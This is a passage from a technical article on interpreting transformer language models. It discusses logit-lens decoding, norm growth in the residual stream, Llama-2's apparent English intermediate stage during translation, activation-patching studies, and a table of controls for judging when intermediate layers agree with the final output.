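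The paper's layer-skipping experiments fit this account. Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's update and recorded how much the later layers' updates changed. Removing a layer from the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but changed the output probabilities about as much as removing an early layer did. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions barely affected predictions for later tokens, except for some layers near the top.

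Scale may partly explain the weak influence on later layers. Each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream, so removing an update much smaller than the stream hardly changes the next sublayer's input. Scale cannot explain the strong effect on the output, because the final normalization also divides by the stream's large norm.

#### What the ten problems leave open

The ten problems contain many token positions, but all of them come from one kind of text. Csordás and colleagues also note that a single cosine can hide a layer that erases one feature while writing another. The pattern was less uniform in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. In the 14B model, later layers contributed more than they did in Llama. The 32B model used all its layers, and the late ones mattered more than the early ones.

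The token ranking also depends on more than the content of the state. The wrong tokens can rank highest because the final gain suits only late layers, because an outlier coordinate affects the logits, or because the decoder omits the average contribution of later layers. If the second half of the network added the same vector for every text, overlap would rise there even if each text's own prediction had formed earlier. Top-five overlap rules out a temperature effect, but not every distortion by the decoder.

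### Turning points in other models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned these curves into numbers for twelve models of the Qwen-2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three datasets, ranging from everyday language to competition mathematics, and expressed each turning point as a fraction of the network's depth:

| Measure | Turning point | Relative depth |
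|---|---|---|
| Cosine between update and stream | Changes from negative to positive | 0.43–0.75 |
| KL divergence from the output | Falls below half its maximum | 0.75–0.95, with one value of 0.07 |
| Top-five overlap | First exceeds 0.3 | 0.86–0.97 |

In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, these turning points occurred at different layers, although they seemed to coincide in Llama 3.1 70B. The cosine changed sign at layer 30, the KL divergence had halved by layer 40, and the overlap passed its threshold at layer 45. The change in how layers write therefore came well before the readout began to match the final output. The thresholds are arbitrary, so the exact number of layers between these points means little.

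In all 36 combinations of model and dataset, the lens's KL divergence reached its turning point no later than its overlap did, and usually earlier. A readout can come closer to the output by becoming less confident in the wrong tokens, before it ranks the right ones highly. Some of the fall in KL divergence may therefore come from a change in temperature.

The value of 0.07 comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, its turning point was layer 1 by the KL measure and layer 23 by overlap. An initial spike in the divergence could cause this. If the divergence were 25 nats at layer 0 and 12 nats for the next twenty layers, it would fall below half its maximum at layer 1. Own-scale decoding makes such spikes more likely, because it enlarges confident mistakes in early layers. Hu and colleagues say that their measures, particularly the two based on the logit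 lens, show some instability. They describe decoding only as applying the model's "output projection", which could mean raw decoding. In that case the KL curve would depend directly on the norm.

#### Input tokens and output tokens

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, compared each state with two tokens, the one the model had just read and the one that followed in the text. On 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, early states of Gemma-2-2B mostly decoded to the token just read. The next token became the more common result only at around layer 17 of 26. In one passage, the state at "musical" still decoded to "musical" in layers 18 to 20, and then to "instrument".

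The cosines between the states and the two tokens' embeddings showed a similar late switch in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, though at different depths. Cosines do not depend on norm, so this switch is a change of direction. The researchers' third measure, a projection onto the line between the two embeddings, depends on the state's norm unless the state is normalized first. Because they compared the states with the real next token, their curves also include positions where the model predicted the wrong token.

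Lys and colleagues tested whether keeping the old token's embedding in the stream does harm. They trained small models that multiply the old stream by a number below 1 before adding a layer's update. When the model learned where to do this, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on four text collections. Shrinking the old stream also turns the state towards the new update, so this intervention changes scale and direction together.

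#### A learned decoder as a check

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a misaligned decoder could cause late convergence. In five Pythia models, the logit lens converged between 61% and 90% of the way through the network. Rare tokens converged later than common ones, with delays ranging from 0.4 layers in Pythia-70M to 7 layers in Pythia-1.4B. With tuned lenses, the delays were 0.73 to 1.25 times as large.

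A learned offset and matrix therefore did not remove the difference between rare and common tokens. This is weaker evidence about the depth at which either group converges, since both could converge earlier by the same amount without changing the difference. The researchers also trained the tuned lenses on random token sequences, which differ greatly from ordinary text and may have produced poorly fitting maps.

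### English before Chinese in Llama-2

A late change is easiest to interpret when two known tokens swap places. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English, passes through English when it works in other languages. One task gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could use the logit lens to read the probabilities of both words, such as "flower" and its Chinese equivalent, at every layer.

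The translation task gave the following pattern in the 80-layer model:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, out of a possible 15 | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy measures how closely a state aligns with the rows of the unembedding. It averages the squared cosine between the state and every row, divides by the average squared cosine over all pairs of rows, and takes the square root. The state's norm cancels, so the late rise in token energy comes from a change in the state's direction.

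#### Why rescaling cannot swap the two words

Let $v_{EN}$ and $v_{ZH}$ be the unembedding rows of the English and Chinese words, with the final gain multiplied in. Llama-2 has no normalization bias, so the gap between their logits is

$$z_{EN} - z_{ZH} = \frac{(v_{EN} - v_{ZH}) \cdot h}{s}$$

The divisor $s$ is positive whether it comes from the early state or the final one, so dividing by it cannot change the sign of the gap. The states for which the two words tie form a plane through the origin. Rescaling moves a state along a ray from the origin, which never crosses that plane. For any single prompt, the switch from English to Chinese therefore requires later layers to change the state's direction.

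The change in direction need not be large. Wendler and colleagues report an average length of 1.52 for the unembedding rows, and normalized states in the 70B model have a length of about 90. Ignoring the gain, one row of average length leads another by 10 logits when their cosines with the state differ by only 0.07.

#### What rescaling can change

Rescaling could hide the English phase altogether, because at the final scale the English word could still rank first but have a probability close to zero, like the leading token in the GPT-2 XL example.

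Rescaling the logits can also change which curve is higher when the curves average over prompts. Suppose the probabilities are computed over only the Chinese and English words, for three prompts. The Chinese word's logit is 4 higher in one prompt, and the English word's is 0.5 higher in each of the other two. The average probability is 58% for Chinese and 42% for English. Multiplying all logits by 4 changes the averages to 41% for Chinese and 59% for English, although the ranking within each prompt stays the same. The layer at which two averaged curves cross therefore depends partly on scale.

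Adding up the probabilities of several tokens for one language has a similar effect. If English has one token with a logit of 3 and French has five with a logit of 2 each, French has more total probability, but doubling the logits puts English ahead. The Chinese results avoid this problem because each word is one token, but the researchers had to account for several spellings and tokenizations in German, French and Russian.

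*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), a study of a multilingual model, adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and also applies a probability threshold of 0.1. It uses raw decoding, $Uh_l$, so whether a token passes the threshold depends on the norm. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a token that leads all others by 5 logits has a probability of 0.5%. It crosses the threshold once its lead reaches 8.2 logits, which takes a norm 1.64 times as large. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate, the norm grows that much in about 11 layers. A language could therefore appear to emerge in the middle of the network even if the residual stream's direction did not change.

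Small norms cannot explain the flat readouts in Llama-2's first 40 layers, because Wendler and colleagues describe every state as a point on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, which amounts to own-scale decoding. The early states must instead have small cosines with the token rows. They may hold information the unembedding does not read, as Wendler and colleagues propose, or outlier coordinates may account for most of their norm. Token energy cannot distinguish these cases.

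#### A test without a decoder

The order of languages could still be an artefact of the lens. If the lens favours common tokens in the middle layers, it would put the English word first even when the state favoured neither language. A tuned lens cannot settle this, and Wendler and colleagues avoided it because its training would map an English-leaning state to the Chinese output and remove the effect they were studying.

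Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, avoided decoding intermediate states. They took sentences that a model translated well in one language direction and poorly in another. They then copied the state at the last prompt token, one layer at a time, from the successful run into the failing one, and let the model finish. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, they found three stages:

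1. At layers 15 and 16, a state copied from a run that translated into English switched the output to English. A state from a different sentence, or an average over many sentences, worked equally well.
2. From layer 17, a state from the same sentence gave better translations than one from a different sentence, so it now carried content.
3. Other target languages took over mostly at layers 22 to 24, and less often. The switch worked in up to 44% of cases when the two target languages were Khmer and Chinese, and in 12% when they were Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish.

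The same order held in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, although the language switch was more gradual in Llama. This supports the claim that English comes before the target language in the states themselves. It does not show that the model had a complete English answer at layer 16, because the layers after the copied state still ran. The copying affected only the last token, which is one reason the weak results for related languages are hard to interpret.

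Qian and Scherrer controlled for norm in their experiment. Averaging many states gives a vector with a smaller norm, so they rescaled the average to the typical norm. In another test, they removed some of a state's features and then restored its original norm. Across three layers, restoring the norm changed the translation score by at most 0.15 points, while removing the features changed it by several points.

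*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise finds that changing a state's direction affects behaviour far more than a comparable change in its length. It attributes this to normalization keeping the states within a narrow band of norms. In a pre-norm model, normalization does this only to the copies that the sublayers read, and the architecture makes the sublayers insensitive to the length of the original state. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how predictions form.

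### Three explanations for late agreement

**The late layers may decide the prediction.** The main evidence is that late layers change token ranks and that removing them changes the output. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families counted a letter in a word, with answers of 1, 2 or 3, and scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Linear probes found that the states contained information about the letters. Copying states between prompts then showed that the MLPs in the last two layers lowered the score of the correct count relative to competing answers. A lens applied just before those layers could therefore disagree with the output and still be right about the state. Kapl and colleagues' depth-grown models also support this view, since training alone delayed their agreement with the output. This evidence shows that late layers matter,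 but an earlier state could still contain most of the prediction in a form the unembedding cannot read.

**The decoder may fail to reveal a prediction that is already in the state.** The tuned lens's lower perplexity fits this explanation, and Qian and Scherrer's results on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, support it without using a lens. Qian and Scherrer copied states from a language in which Gemma-3-4B answered correctly into one in which it had failed. Accuracy was 0.22 when the state came from layer 16 and 0.71 when it came from layer 17, halfway through the network. With the layer 17 state, the patched run gave the same answer as the successful run in 80% of cases, so that state carried enough information to determine most answers. But 17 layers still followed, and they may have computed the answer letter from the copied content.

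Ranking and confidence may settle at different depths. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the logit lens and tuned lens to protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. The top prediction often stopped changing well before the last layer, while later layers adjusted the confidence and brought the distribution closer to the output. Such a model therefore agrees with its output early by top-token match but late by KL divergence. The order was reversed in the Qwen-2.5 models, where KL divergence fell before top-five overlap rose. The two studies used different thresholds, and choosing among about 20 amino acids is much easier than ranking a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens. Llama-2 shows a third pattern, in which confidence rises halfway through the layers and the top token changes language near the end.

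The third explanation is compatible with the other two. A curve of KL divergence against depth can reflect real reordering, a badly fitting decoder and a change in confidence at once, in proportions that may differ between models.

### Controls

Some late agreement would occur even if each layer wrote an unrelated vector, because the final state is a sum that includes every earlier state. In the toy calculation with independent writes of equal length, the cosine between the state after layer $l$ of $L$ and the final state is about $\sqrt{l/L}$, or 0.95 at layer 72 of 80. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* makes a related point about similarity between layers, using a measure of how many distinct states a network passes through. For independent updates of this kind, the measure stays below 2 at any depth. Divided by depth, it differed by at most 0.018 between nine trained models and versions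 with random weights. High similarity between layers is therefore not evidence that the layers do nothing.

A shared average can also make states look more alike than their text-specific parts are. If two states share a component of length 10 and each has its own component of length 3, with all three components at right angles, their cosine is 0.92. Subtracting each layer's average over many texts removes the shared component and reduces the cosine to 0. Csordás and colleagues found cosines close to 1 between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which they attribute to this crowding in a shared direction.

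The first token can also distort averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, its norm peaks at about 310 times the usual size, which would quadruple the mean norm in a 100-token prompt. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports that this model's similarity measure was 24% below the value for independent updates when averaged in the usual way, and 41% below it when the first token was excluded.

A study of late agreement could apply six controls to the same set of states. If agreement is still late after a control, the cause listed for that control in the third column does not fully explain the lateness.

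| Control | Procedure | Cause it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Report token rank or top-five overlap alongside KL divergence | A wrong temperature, if the model has no bias terms | Poorly fitting gain, outliers that the unembedding reads, missing average of later layers |
| Cosine after centring | Subtract each layer's average state, then compare with the centred final state | Norm growth and a component shared by all texts | Whether the unembedding reads the directions that changed |
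| Final-scale decoding | Divide every state by the final state's size | Confidence that comes from dividing early states by their own smaller size | Wrong rankings, which stay the same without a bias |
| Per-layer temperature | Fit one multiplier per layer on separate text, after the normalization | Any mismatch in overall confidence, including one caused by outliers | Every error in the order of tokens |
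| Random-direction baseline | Rebuild the stream from random updates of the measured lengths and decode it | Agreement that arises only because each state is part of the final sum | A decoder that suits late states better than early ones |
| Dropping first-position tokens | Leave out position 0 and any padding before averaging | A few very long states that dominate the average | Outlier coordinates that are large at every position |
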